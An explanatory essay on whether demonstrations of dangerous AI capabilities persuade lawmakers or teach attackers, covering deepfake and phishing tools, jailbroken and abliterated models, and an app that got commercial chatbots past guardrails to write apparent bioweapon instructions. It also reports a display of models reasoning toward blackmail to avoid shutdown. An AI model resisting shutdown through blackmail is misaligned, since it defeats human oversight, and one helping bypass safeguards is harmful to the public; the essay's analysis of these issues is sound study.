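# Do hands-on demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities change beliefs or spread know-how?

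## What the demonstrations are and the two effects in dispute

In the debate over AI risk, a capability demonstration shows people something harmful that an AI system can do, in order to inform or persuade them. It can be live, recorded or interactive. Nonprofits, student groups, AI companies and government-funded researchers give these demonstrations to the public and to lawmakers. The organisers hope that people who have seen a danger will judge it better. Critics doubt this, and some worry that criminals will also learn from the demonstrations.

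One of the simplest demonstrations is the Deepfake Sandbox, a browser tool that CivAI (2024), an American nonprofit, launched on 23 July 2024. The visitor takes a selfie and about five seconds later gets back a fake photograph of themselves. The site then explains what such pictures mean for society and ends with a timeline of possible future risks. CivAI's *Introducing the Deepfake Sandbox* lists misuses that include sexual images made without the subject's consent and a general loss of trust in photographs and video. The tool is for people aged 16 and over, and under CivAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) the server deletes the pictures immediately unless the user shares them on social media.

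Deepfakes and phishing are staples of these demonstrations. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered and that passes for a real person or event. In phishing, which is much older than today's AI systems, someone sends a deceptive message to get the recipient to click, pay or reveal information. Language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a different message for every victim at almost no cost.

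The terms "jailbreak" and "uncensored model" are also easily confused. Companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer anyway while its safeguards are still in place. An uncensored model is one whose trained refusals have been removed or were never added. Even specialists mix up the two terms. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with funding from the Department of Homeland Security, calls its modified models "jailbroken". It also distinguishes "uncensored" models, which refuse less often, from "abliterated" ones, which have no guardrails left. According to NCITE, there are more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023. Anyone can download one for free and run it on their own computer, where no company or police force can see the questions. Nobody can recall a model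 that thousands of people have already copied, whereas a company can patch a jailbreak in its own chatbot.

CivAI, short for Civic AI Security Program, makes software demonstrations rather than research papers. Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, software engineers who had met at a property software company, founded it in 2023 after ChatGPT convinced them that the matter was urgent. CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to government and civil society groups, on subjects from elections to fraud against the elderly. Its audiences have included staff of the federal standards agency NIST, police around Washington and the retirees' association AARP. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, the founders do not pitch particular policies to lawmakers. People outside CivAI also use its material, including the chief information security officer for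 Arizona's secretary of state, who took it to election officials in the state's 15 counties.

The public catalogue on CivAI's website covers more than fraud. It includes a tool that writes fake tweets to discourage voting, a game in which the player tries to persuade an AI by speaking to it, and a display of leading models reasoning their way to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The worry about teaching criminals applies to demonstrations of misuse, but hardly to the blackmail display, which concerns what an AI system might do of its own accord.

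### Kinds of demonstration

In some demonstrations, the audience only watches. In May 2026, executives of the AI company Anthropic ran Mythos for members of the House Homeland Security Committee. Mythos is a model with advanced hacking abilities that the company had held back from full public release. A committee aide told Government Executive that the members saw it identify software vulnerabilities and reason through them (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026).

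Visitors to an exhibit by MAIA, a student AI-safety group at MIT, also mostly watched and listened. The exhibit was part of an exhibition in a House office building on 24 February 2025, where research groups from 14 universities showed their work, according to Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). The students had built a system that made automated phone calls. It gathered public details about a business, such as its opening hours, and dialled the number. A language model then chose what to say, adapting to the replies, and a synthetic voice spoke the words. Staffers could hear recordings of calls to businesses that had volunteered, and the students planned to call a willing business live when feasible. The calls did little except waste the time of whoever answered. But thousands of such calls could overwhelm an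 emergency line or flood a congressional office with messages from fake constituents, as MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* explains.

A more personal version makes the viewer the simulated target. Ian Krietzberg, a technology reporter, described one he sat through in early 2024 in Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024). CivAI's founders pasted in a link to his LinkedIn page, and half a minute later the software had written a 300-word email serving him with a subpoena in a fictitious case about a real coworker. It used a five-year-old profile picture to make fake photographs of him behind bars, holding a gun and kicking a cat. It cloned his voice from an old YouTube interview in about a minute. A four-word prompt produced a fake *New York Times* article about him winning a triathlon, which included rumours of doping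 that nobody had requested.

Viewers can also operate the system themselves. On 1 September 2026, NCITE set up seven laptop stations in a House hearing room, where members of Congress and their staff typed their own questions into models that do not refuse. A phishing tool that CivAI made with the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit that teaches online safety, lets users act as the attacker against a public figure of their choice. The software profiles that person from public information and writes a tailored email. The user can then reply to the email or click its link to see where it leads. Everything in the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *AI and the Future of Phishing* is simulated.

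"Hands-on" covers both operating the system and being its simulated target, rather than only reading or hearing about it. The roles can overlap in practice, as they do for a user of the Deepfake Sandbox, who is both operator and target. At a CivAI session for legislative staff in Sacramento in 2025, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal lent his face and voice while the rest of the room watched. The roles may also affect people differently. Seeing one's own face in a fake makes the danger feel personal, while typing one's own question mainly removes the suspicion that somebody rigged the demonstration. A demonstration that combines the roles cannot show which one mattered.

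Access to the demonstrations also varies. Anyone can open the sandbox or the phishing tool, but CivAI shows a set of cyberattack demonstrations only to organisations it has approved. CivAI's *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* says this restriction is meant to prevent misuse. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) reports that CivAI keeps its demonstration of biological misuse private for a similar reason. CivAI also limits the public version of its phishing exercise. Krietzberg's private session used a private individual's profile, whereas *The Future of Phishing* invites visitors to name a public or fictional person, neither of whom is a fraudster's usual victim.

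Classified sessions have the narrowest audience. OpenAI and Anthropic each held one for House Homeland Security staff in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In July 2023, defence, intelligence and White House officials gave about 70 senators a classified briefing on AI, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. Neither account mentions a running model, so these may have been talks rather than demonstrations. The Mythos showing was behind closed doors but presumably unclassified, since CyberScoop reported that committee Democrats were asking Anthropic for a classified briefing. Closing the session kept the screen private, but the aide who had been in the room described the event to the press.

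The argument about attackers depends more on what a demonstration shows than on who is watching. Some demonstrations show only a result, such as a finished photograph, a cloned voice or an email, while others show a procedure that a viewer could follow later. In CivAI's *How Far Will AI Go?*, the visitor chooses a topic, such as hiding an affair with a coworker, and a publicly available AI model writes step-by-step instructions. CivAI picked topics that are "unethical, but not meaningfully dangerous or illegal", so the visitor learns that the model will comply without learning how to do serious harm.

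At NCITE's session in September, a model answered a staffer's question with a step-by-step plan for a terrorist attack. The plan had the form of a procedure, but a congressional aide reading it on a laptop could not tell whether it would have worked. The MIT exhibit falls between showing a result and giving a procedure. It produced a phone call, but the students also explained to visitors how the parts fitted together, and their web page names the commercial services they used.

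### Belief and know-how

The dispute involves two separate questions, the first of which is what the viewer comes to believe. The relevant belief is what researchers call risk perception, a person's judgment of how likely, how severe and how personally close a danger is. It can change without new facts. Krietzberg had written about AI for months before his session and said none of the information was new to him, yet he came away frightened for his younger cousins.

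A demonstration can strengthen a belief without making it more accurate. Krietzberg also noticed that the pictures and the fake article were unconvincing under a little scrutiny. A viewer who missed the flaws would overestimate what the software could do in early 2024, while one who noticed only the flaws would underestimate what it might soon be able to do.

The other question is what a would-be attacker learns. The measure is uplift, the increase in someone's ability to cause harm over what they could already do by other means. A page of instructions gives no uplift to a person who could have found it with a search engine.

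CivAI's public tool illustrates uplift from AI systems with a simple calculation. CivAI estimates that the number of people able to carry out certain dangerous activities rises as AI assistance improves, from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000 in 2026 and a projected 1.5 million in 2028. It assumes that 0.001% of them would do so, which gives 0.3 people in 2022 (rounded to zero), 2 in 2026 and 15 in 2028. Uplift from a demonstration is a much narrower quantity, the number of people who become able to do harm only because they saw or read about the demonstration.

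The number of willing attackers a demonstration reaches depends on the size of its audience. At CivAI's rate, a hundred people in a hearing room would include 0.001 willing attackers on average, and ten million visitors to a website would include 100. Both numbers are crude. People looking for a method are more likely than others to visit a page that offers one, and a page that teaches nothing new adds no risk, however many people read it.

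A demonstration can change beliefs without providing uplift, or provide uplift without changing beliefs. The first effect depends on what the viewer already thought and the second on what the attacker already had, and the viewer and the attacker are usually different people. A recording of a cloned voice can alarm a listener without helping a fraudster, who can already get the cloning software. A detailed technical walkthrough can leave a sceptical audience unmoved and still give one reader the know-how they lacked. A familiar trick shown to security professionals probably has neither effect.

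Uncensored models are a difficult case because a single fact about them may both change beliefs and spread know-how. Sam Hunter, who co-leads the NCITE project, said that representatives were generally surprised that such models exist and are so easy to obtain. That is useful for a legislator to know, but it is also the first thing a novice attacker would have to find out. This makes it an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Organisers can separate the two effects to some degree. At a House session in April 2026 they concealed the names of the models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), and lawmakers did not need the names to be alarmed.

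### How to read the experiments

Audience reactions at a demonstration are weak evidence about belief. People who come to an event on the dangers of AI may already be worried, reporters interview them minutes after a shocking demonstration, and nobody knows what they would have said after reading a two-page memo on the same subject.

A randomized experiment deals with this by assigning people to groups at random, treating the groups differently and then measuring the same thing in all of them. The groups should start out alike on average, in worry, age, politics and everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* to compare AI with human experts at writing phishing emails aimed at particular people. They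 divided 101 participants into four groups, including a control group that served as the baseline. Uplift studies also assign people at random, some to attempt a task with an AI model and others with only the internet.

To isolate the effect of a demonstration being hands-on, an experiment has to give the control group the same facts in writing. If the control group sees nothing, a difference between the groups might come from the facts rather than the hands-on format.

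Studies measure belief on different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is the usual spread of people's answers around the average, and the effect is

effect in SD = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose people rate their concern about voice cloning from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points. Those who tried a demonstration average 60 and those who did not average 55, so the effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 SD. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who tried the demonstration is more concerned than about 58% of those who did not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That share would be 69% for an effect of 0.5 SD and 79% for 0.8 SD.

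Researchers who find that a demonstration changed people's concern still don't know whether it improved their judgement. To find out, they have to measure discernment, the ability to tell fake from real, by showing people genuine items along with the fakes. Someone who calls every video fake after a deepfake demonstration will catch all the fakes but misjudge every genuine video.

Estimates from small studies are also imprecise. Splitting 101 participants evenly into four groups puts about 25 in each, and the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 0.55 standard deviations (SD) either way. A true effect of 0.2 SD could easily appear as zero or as three times its actual size. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 0.09 SD.

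## The case for showing people the danger directly

Lucas Hansen of CivAI, who gives such demonstrations, told Krietzberg that policymakers had already heard "a bajillion times" how AI makes cybercriminals faster and reduces the skill they need. But "it hits qualitatively differently when you see it for yourself," he said in the Hermiston Herald article, and even more so when the attack is personalised and the viewer can interact with it. In his view, a demonstration convinces viewers that a threat they thought might be real definitely is.

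AI companies have also complained that their warnings go unheeded. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said of AI's potential to help people make biological weapons that "the world is not taking us seriously", as Gross reported. In the same article, Neil Sahota, who advises the United Nations on AI, worried that governments would not get serious until an attack had caused massive pain, and Hansen agreed. If lawmakers act only on dangers they have experienced, a simulated attack would teach them with much less harm than a real one.

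The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, made the same case for its 2025 exhibition for Congress. Congressional staffers and Representative Bill Foster of Illinois tried tools there, including one that made audio deepfakes. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, said the event let policymakers experience the dangers "firsthand". The group reported that he was confident it would help motivate Congress to pass legislation.

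CivAI's founders describe a different goal. Siddharth Hiregowdara told Pluribus News that he hoped lawmakers would act on the present state of the technology and not on "some outdated impression of it". A demonstration that left a lawmaker with an exaggerated fear of deepfakes would fail by his standard, but it would succeed by Green-Lowe's if the lawmaker then voted for a bill.

### From a remote risk to a decision

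Both groups make their case in everyday language, but it rests on four linked psychological claims: that abstract risks feel remote, that a vivid, personal experience makes them feel close, that closeness raises concern, and that concern changes decisions.

The usual theory behind the first claim is construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). According to the theory, people think about a thing more abstractly the further it seems from their direct experience. This psychological distance can be in time, in space, social (how unlike oneself the people involved are) or hypothetical (how unlikely or unreal the thing seems). Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about love and well-dressed guests. The day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Most legislators think about "AI-enabled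 fraud" as abstractly as people think about next year's wedding.

A demonstration shortens several of these distances at once. The fake photograph shows the viewer's own face, the software makes it on the spot, and the result proves that it can be done. Trope and Liberman also hold that the four distances are connected in people's minds, and that picturing something more concretely makes it feel nearer. Their theory therefore predicts that a deepfake of the viewer will make fraud seem sooner and more likely as well as more personal, and that the same fake of a celebrity will do less. Hansen drew this distinction when he told Krietzberg that the deepfakes of Taylor Swift had been all over the news, but that much of the story would be deepfakes of "whatever random woman that you know".

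However, the theory is now in doubt. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested its central claim on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, they chose between an abstract description of its purpose and a concrete description of how it is done. In the original 1998 experiment, distance made people choose the abstract description more often, by 0.92 SD, but the new estimate was only 0.08 SD. For distance in space, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04 SD, and for likelihood it was 0.03 SD. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, which disappeared once the researchers controlled for the abstract descriptions sounding nicer.

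Participants had clearly noticed the distances, so a weak set-up does not explain the result. But the experiments relied on a single questionnaire, and they tested only whether distance makes people think abstractly, not whether a concrete experience makes a danger feel close. The demonstrators' argument depends on the second claim. CivAI could give up the theory about distance and keep its claim, but it would then need separate evidence that a deepfake of one's own face makes fraud seem more likely.

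A better-established idea leads to the same prediction about likelihood. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked people, for instance, whether the letter K more often comes first or third in English words. Most people said first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but K is more common in third place.

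A demonstration gives the viewer an example that is easy to recall. Someone who has heard a clone of their own voice should therefore judge voice-cloning fraud to be more common than they did before, even though a staged clone is no evidence of how often criminals do the same. The availability heuristic also predicts that the effect will weaken as the memory fades, and that viewers will overrate the dangers they saw relative to those they didn't.

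The last two claims, about concern and decisions, fit a theory that Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues proposed in *Risk as Feelings* (2001). They argue that people facing a risk assess how likely and how bad the outcome is, and at the same time have a feeling about it, such as fear or dread. The feeling depends on how vividly they can imagine the outcome and whether they have been exposed to it personally. When the assessment and the feeling conflict, the feeling often has more influence. For example, many people are afraid of flying even though they know that plane crashes are very rare.

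On this theory, a demonstration can change how someone reacts to a danger without changing their factual beliefs, which fits Krietzberg's fear after a session in which he learned nothing new. But Loewenstein and colleagues also report that feelings about risk barely respond to changes in probability. If so, a demonstration of a one-in-a-million attack should frighten people about as much as an equally vivid demonstration of a common one.

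One piece of evidence that danger feels worse when it is one's own comes from a small study of 115 students. The students imagined discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, with five miles still to go and no other transport around. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their own worry at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16. They also thought they would be more likely than the average student to get out and walk. This evidence is weak because people like to believe they are more sensible than average, which would produce the same answers.

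The best evidence that feelings matter for decisions comes from a 1997 card game experiment by Bechara and colleagues, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Players drew from four decks. Two paid more per card but held occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, understood the game and wanted to win, but they went back to the bad decks sooner after a loss than other players did and often went bankrupt. Unlike the patients' skin, the other players' skin showed signs of arousal just before they drew from a bad deck.

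CivAI says that its demonstrations foster "gut-level understanding", and the card game suggests why that might be valuable, since knowing about the danger did little to help the patients. Loewenstein and colleagues add a qualification. The experimenters had designed the game to reward caution. If the risky decks had paid better on average, the patients would have beaten the healthy players, whose fear would have held them back. Likewise, a gut reaction to AI-enabled crime improves a lawmaker's decisions only if the danger is about as large as it feels.

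Lawmakers also decide mainly on behalf of other people, so fear may affect their votes less than their personal choices. In a 1995 experiment by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman, also described in *Risk as Feelings*, anxious people were more cautious than others when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for a hypothetical other person. A legislator who has seen a fake photograph of themselves in prison might change their passwords but still vote as they would have before.

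A demonstration might persuade a legislator more if the victim is a particular person rather than the legislator or the public at large. Hsee and Weber found in 1997 that students expected a stranger sitting across the room to be nearly as wary of a gamble as they were, but expected the average student to be less wary. Hsee and Weber suggested that people project their own feelings more easily onto someone they can see than onto an abstraction. By that logic, a voice clone of a colleague's elderly mother could affect a vote on fraud more than a clone of the legislator's voice, though none of these studies involved voting.

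### Checking a company's word

Spoken warnings sometimes alarm lawmakers. In September 2026, Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". The warnings alone seem to have caused this alarm, although some members had already seen demonstrations that year. But Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

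The second argument for demonstrations rests on this kind of distrust and doesn't depend on a theory of emotion. Suppose a company tells a congressional office that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and a nonprofit sends the office a memo saying that it doesn't. Staff who cannot test the chatbot have to choose whom to believe, unless they watch it answer a dangerous request.

Hiregowdara described such a case in TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. CivAI had built a private app that got well-known commercial models to produce what looked like instructions for making biological weapons, and had shown it at about two dozen meetings in Washington. At one meeting, according to Hiregowdara, senior congressional staff who worked on national security were shocked because lobbyists for a major AI company had visited two weeks earlier and told them that guardrails prevented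 this.

The lobbyists had made a general claim, so a single counterexample was enough to refute it. The staff did not need to trust CivAI's motives or understand how a language model works. CivAI calls this sort of evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". But if the model had refused, the staff would have learned little, since somebody else might still have found a way round the safeguards.

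A demonstration also settles less than it may seem to at the time. The app showed that the models would answer, but not that their answers would help an attacker. TIME's reporter, who was not a biologist, could not tell whether they would. CivAI said that independent experts in biology and virology had judged the steps "by and large correct". Google replied that it could not verify this without seeing the research. Anthropic's own trials had found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the app, fell short of the company's threshold for danger. The staff therefore still had to weigh one side's word against another's to judge whether the danger was real.

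The app that TIME saw used older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the companies had since strengthened the safeguards on their newer ones. The lobbyists may have been truthfully describing the newer models. But a few months earlier, Hansen had shown Gross a similar demonstration with Claude 4.0 Sonnet, then a current model, so the weakness was not limited to old models. The story about the lobbyists comes from Hiregowdara alone, and he named neither the company nor the office.

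### What could go wrong, and who chooses what to show

Each of the four links in the psychological chain is a separate empirical claim that could be false. A viewer shown a phishing email about themselves might admire it as a clever trick without realizing that a similar one could reach their own inbox. Another might feel the danger strongly but decide that nothing can be done. A worried legislator might still not act because of their party, donors or constituents.

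The chain can also hold at every link and still achieve very little. Suppose that a demonstration makes fraud feel 0.8 SD closer, that each SD of closeness adds 0.3 SD of concern, and that each SD of concern adds 0.3 SD of support for a new law. If the demonstration works only through this chain, its effect on support is

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07 SD.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a large effect on the first measure can shrink to one that an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would often miss. The Arizona official who uses CivAI's material describes the first link when he tells Pluribus News that "if I make a deepfake of you, that changes you". Experiments that compare experience with description have to test the other links.

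Most of the demonstrators also want regulation. CivAI takes policy positions publicly, though its founders may not pitch them in briefings. Its *Press* page lists an October 2025 call for an independent regulator and an August 2026 opinion article arguing for policies on powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2026 CivAI told NBC that regulation "couldn't be more urgent". The Center for AI Policy condemned the California governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on AI developers. NCITE is a partial exception because it is a government-funded research centre.

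Organisers who want regulation have a reason to show the model that complies, the attempt that worked and the most alarming use, though this does not make their demonstration false. NCITE's material was more balanced in one respect. As the House Homeland Security Committee described, it showed a model with safeguards refusing a request for an attack plan and a model without them answering the same request. Lawmakers could see that safeguards stop some requests. Viewers who see only the model without safeguards won't remember seeing a refusal, so by Tversky and Kahneman's reasoning they will probably underestimate how often models refuse.

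## The case that demonstrations mislead, or fail to persuade sceptics

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks advanced AI could well wipe out humanity, but he expects that many people who disagree with him won't change their minds after seeing a demonstration. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a capable human mind can, and about demonstrations in which an AI system misbehaves, like CivAI's blackmail display. Much of his reasoning also applies to demonstrations of voice cloning or phishing emails.

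A sceptic who understands how AI systems work may look at the code and training data behind an alarming demonstration and say that of course the system would do that under those conditions. Since nothing terrible or surprising happened, the sceptic sees no reason to worry more than before. Byrnes points out that a sceptic can respond this way to any demonstration. Software only ever follows its code, so nothing it does will surprise a person who reasons about code well enough. People who could not have predicted the result may respond the same way, because it will seem obvious in hindsight.

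Byrnes does not find this reassuring. Human brains also work through their steps mechanically, and so would an invading army of aliens, but that would not make the aliens any less dangerous.

Byrnes's suggested reply first concedes the sceptic's point, then explains that people dismiss the risk for different reasons. Some misjudge how algorithms behave, others expect too much of people or institutions, and many haven't thought the matter through. A demonstration of an algorithm corrects only a mistake about algorithms. A sceptic who expected the result may still be wrong about the risk, but the demonstration was meant for people who didn't expect it. Byrnes adds that demonstrators should ideally quote real people making the claim that the demonstration disproves. CivAI's story about the lobbyists almost does this, but it doesn't name the company, so nobody can check what the lobbyists said.

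### Which doubt a demonstration answers

In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, one commenter blamed weak demonstrations. In the commenter's analogy, a person who had never seen a gun might understand the chemistry and the blueprints and still laugh at the idea that a small lump of metal could hurt anyone from a distance, but would stop laughing once somebody shot an apple out of their hand. Byrnes agreed that some people would change their minds, but he gave the example of someone who believes that no company or government would ever let a lethal AI loose, a belief that only a real disaster could refute.

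Another commenter sorted sceptics by what they doubt. Some think very capable AI is centuries away, some that a truly intelligent machine would be kind, and some that people would keep control of it whatever it wanted. A demonstration of capability can persuade only the first group, and the commenter thought many of them changed their minds after ChatGPT. Demonstrations of bad motives are less effective because a sceptic can reply that a smarter system would know better, especially if the demonstrator told the AI to behave badly. The commenter saw no way to demonstrate a takeover.

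The same distinction applies to misuse. A legislator may doubt that software can clone a voice, or may accept that it can but doubt that a new law would stop criminals from using it. Hearing a cloned voice settles the first doubt, but even a more convincing clone would not show whether the law would work.

One sceptic in the discussion said Byrnes's caricature was fair. They said they would not worry more however often they saw an AI pursue the goal it had been given, and that examples of human foolishness would not persuade them to support foolish laws. But they also named results that would change their mind, such as a model trained only to predict text starting to pursue some goal single-mindedly. Demonstrators should welcome more sceptics who, like this one, say in advance what would count as evidence.

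People worried about AI also make a version of this objection. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that a future AGI need not work like today's language models, just as language models do not work like the hand-written computer opponents in shooting games of the 2000s. If so, a chatbot's behaviour, whether alarming or reassuring, provides almost no evidence about whether AGI will be dangerous. The argument does not apply to demonstrations of fraud or phishing, which concern existing software.

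### How far a viewer should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows when the unmoved sceptic is right. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the demonstration if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If the demonstration is three times as likely when the danger is real, the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If it is only 1.05 times as likely, the odds become 1.05 to 9, or about a 10.4% chance.

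Byrnes's knowledgeable sceptic is in effect claiming a ratio close to 1, because they would have expected the same result either way. Under Bayes' rule, they are right if they really expected it. Someone who gave the danger a 10% chance and was 95% sure the demonstration would work cannot consistently put the danger above 10.5% after seeing it work (0.10 ÷ 0.95). To reach 25%, they must have given the demonstration at most a 40% chance of working (0.10 ÷ 0.40). But a sceptic who says "I knew it would do that" may be misremembering. Demonstrators could check by asking viewers to write down a prediction before the model answers.

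The ratio also depends on which claim the viewer is considering. CivAI's biology app disproved the claim that guardrails always stop such requests. It is much weaker evidence about whether somebody will use a chatbot to carry out a biological attack in the next ten years, because an attack also requires working instructions and someone with the skill and desire to follow them. A national security staffer could reasonably be shocked that the guardrails failed and barely change their estimate of the chance of an attack.

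Viewers can also overestimate the danger if they treat an example the demonstrator picked as though it were random. For example, a model might give a dangerous answer to 30% of requests if the danger is real and to 10% if it is not. A viewer who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then sees a dangerous answer to one randomly chosen request, should raise that estimate to 25%, because such an answer is three times as likely if the danger is real. If the model refuses, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

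Now suppose that the demonstrator tries 30 requests the night before and shows the viewer one that worked. The chance of finding at least one is more than 99.9% if the danger is real, but it is also 96% if the danger is not real (1 − 0.9³⁰). The ratio of these chances is only 1.04, so the viewer should put the probability that the danger is real at 10.4%. A viewer who mistakes the prepared success for a typical attempt will put it at 25%. The demonstrator has not faked anything, but the mistake is natural because the viewer can't see the other 29 attempts.

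Demonstrators could avoid this by reporting how many attempts they made, or by letting the audience choose the requests. NCITE let its audience choose in September 2026. The organisers still chose the models, but they could not have picked only requests they knew would work.

### Learning from a few examples

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues studied a related problem in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) by giving students choices between two gambles. Some students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Others had to learn about the gambles by pressing two buttons on a computer screen. Each press showed one random outcome, and they could press as often as they liked before making the choice that counted.

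In one problem, the students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the probabilities, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned from experience. These percentages are rough because only about 25 students in each group faced this problem. In the five other problems, rare outcomes also had less influence on the students who had learned from experience.

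Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, seven or eight times per button. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷). The students also gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently.

These results complicate the claim that experiencing a danger teaches people more than reading about it. Most people use chatbots for recipes, emails and homework, so they may underrate a rare misuse for the same reason that Hertwig's students underrated the large loss. A demonstration could correct that. But it shows the rare event deliberately, whereas nobody chose the students' draws. Someone who has seen one request and one dangerous answer may conclude that such answers are normal. A sentence saying that the model complied with 3 out of 30 requests would be less vivid, but it would give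 the rate, which people can't learn from either everyday use or a demonstration.

### Convincing text and working instructions

Someone who weighs probabilities perfectly can still misjudge a demonstration. Language models write fluent, orderly prose whether or not it is correct, so a non-specialist who reads a model's laboratory instructions learns almost nothing about whether they would work. CivAI's app made its instructions even more convincing by letting the viewer click a button to have the model clarify any step, although a clear explanation of a wrong step looks much like one of a right step.

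In the dispute over the app that TIME reported on in January 2026, no one directly contradicted anyone else. CivAI's outside experts had called the recipes "by and large correct", but neither the reporter nor Google could verify them. Google added that a specialist in the weapons involved should also assess whether anyone could replicate the recipes. TIME did not report who CivAI's experts were, how many there were or what they counted as a mistake.

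An expert reviewer's verdict is still much better evidence than the reporter's astonishment. Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of sound instructions and 30% of flawed ones. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the instructions being sound, while the text alone has a ratio near 1 for a layperson. Nearly all the evidence in such a demonstration therefore comes from the reviewer, who is not in the room, although the audience is watching the screen.

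Instructions can also be "by and large correct" and still fail. If a procedure has 20 steps, each step is 95% likely to be right and any error ruins the result, the whole procedure is right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). These numbers are invented, and not all real errors are fatal. More importantly, an experienced biologist would notice and fix some of them, so instructions that are worthless to a beginner could still be useful to a professional.

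Experts who have read such output tend to distinguish between the help it gives novices and the help it gives skilled people. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), an unnamed scientist described 8,000 words of instructions that Google's research tool had written for making a virus. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. The newspaper also showed chatbot transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compared viruses to the finest clocks and doubted that a do-it-yourselfer could take apart and reassemble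 a Swiss watch, but he too was worried about experienced people.

A congressional staffer who watches a chatbot explain each step in plain English will probably imagine an amateur following along, but if these experts are right, the staffer should imagine someone with laboratory training.

The companies rejected the transcripts as evidence of danger. Google's biologists found that the information was public and not harmful, and Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said that plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act. Both companies have an interest in that answer, but Sanderford's distinction is sound, and controlled trials of novices are designed to test it. Some of the alarm also comes from experts. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot, was so shaken by its plan for an attack that he went for a walk to clear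 his head. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the chatbot, so the public cannot examine the system that alarmed him.

Some researchers think the sceptics overrate hands-on skill. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* challenges the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a task and find hard to write down. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. It also reports that three models from 2024, including an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave accurate instructions in conversation. Hiregowdara similarly argues that chatbots supply the practical tips people expect them to lack.

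Anthropic's trials, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of the threshold for danger, are compatible with RAND's finding, because a model can describe a procedure accurately without enabling a beginner to carry it out. But Anthropic later introduced stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. A viewer who overestimated the older models may therefore, by luck, have had a fairly accurate idea of later ones.

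In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a dangerous pathogen, and it accurately told him which raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague carried them in a box into a White House meeting on biological risks, the Times reported. The demonstration showed that an expert could obtain real materials using a chatbot's list. It did not show that a beginner could obtain them, or that a beginner could assemble them, since nobody had.

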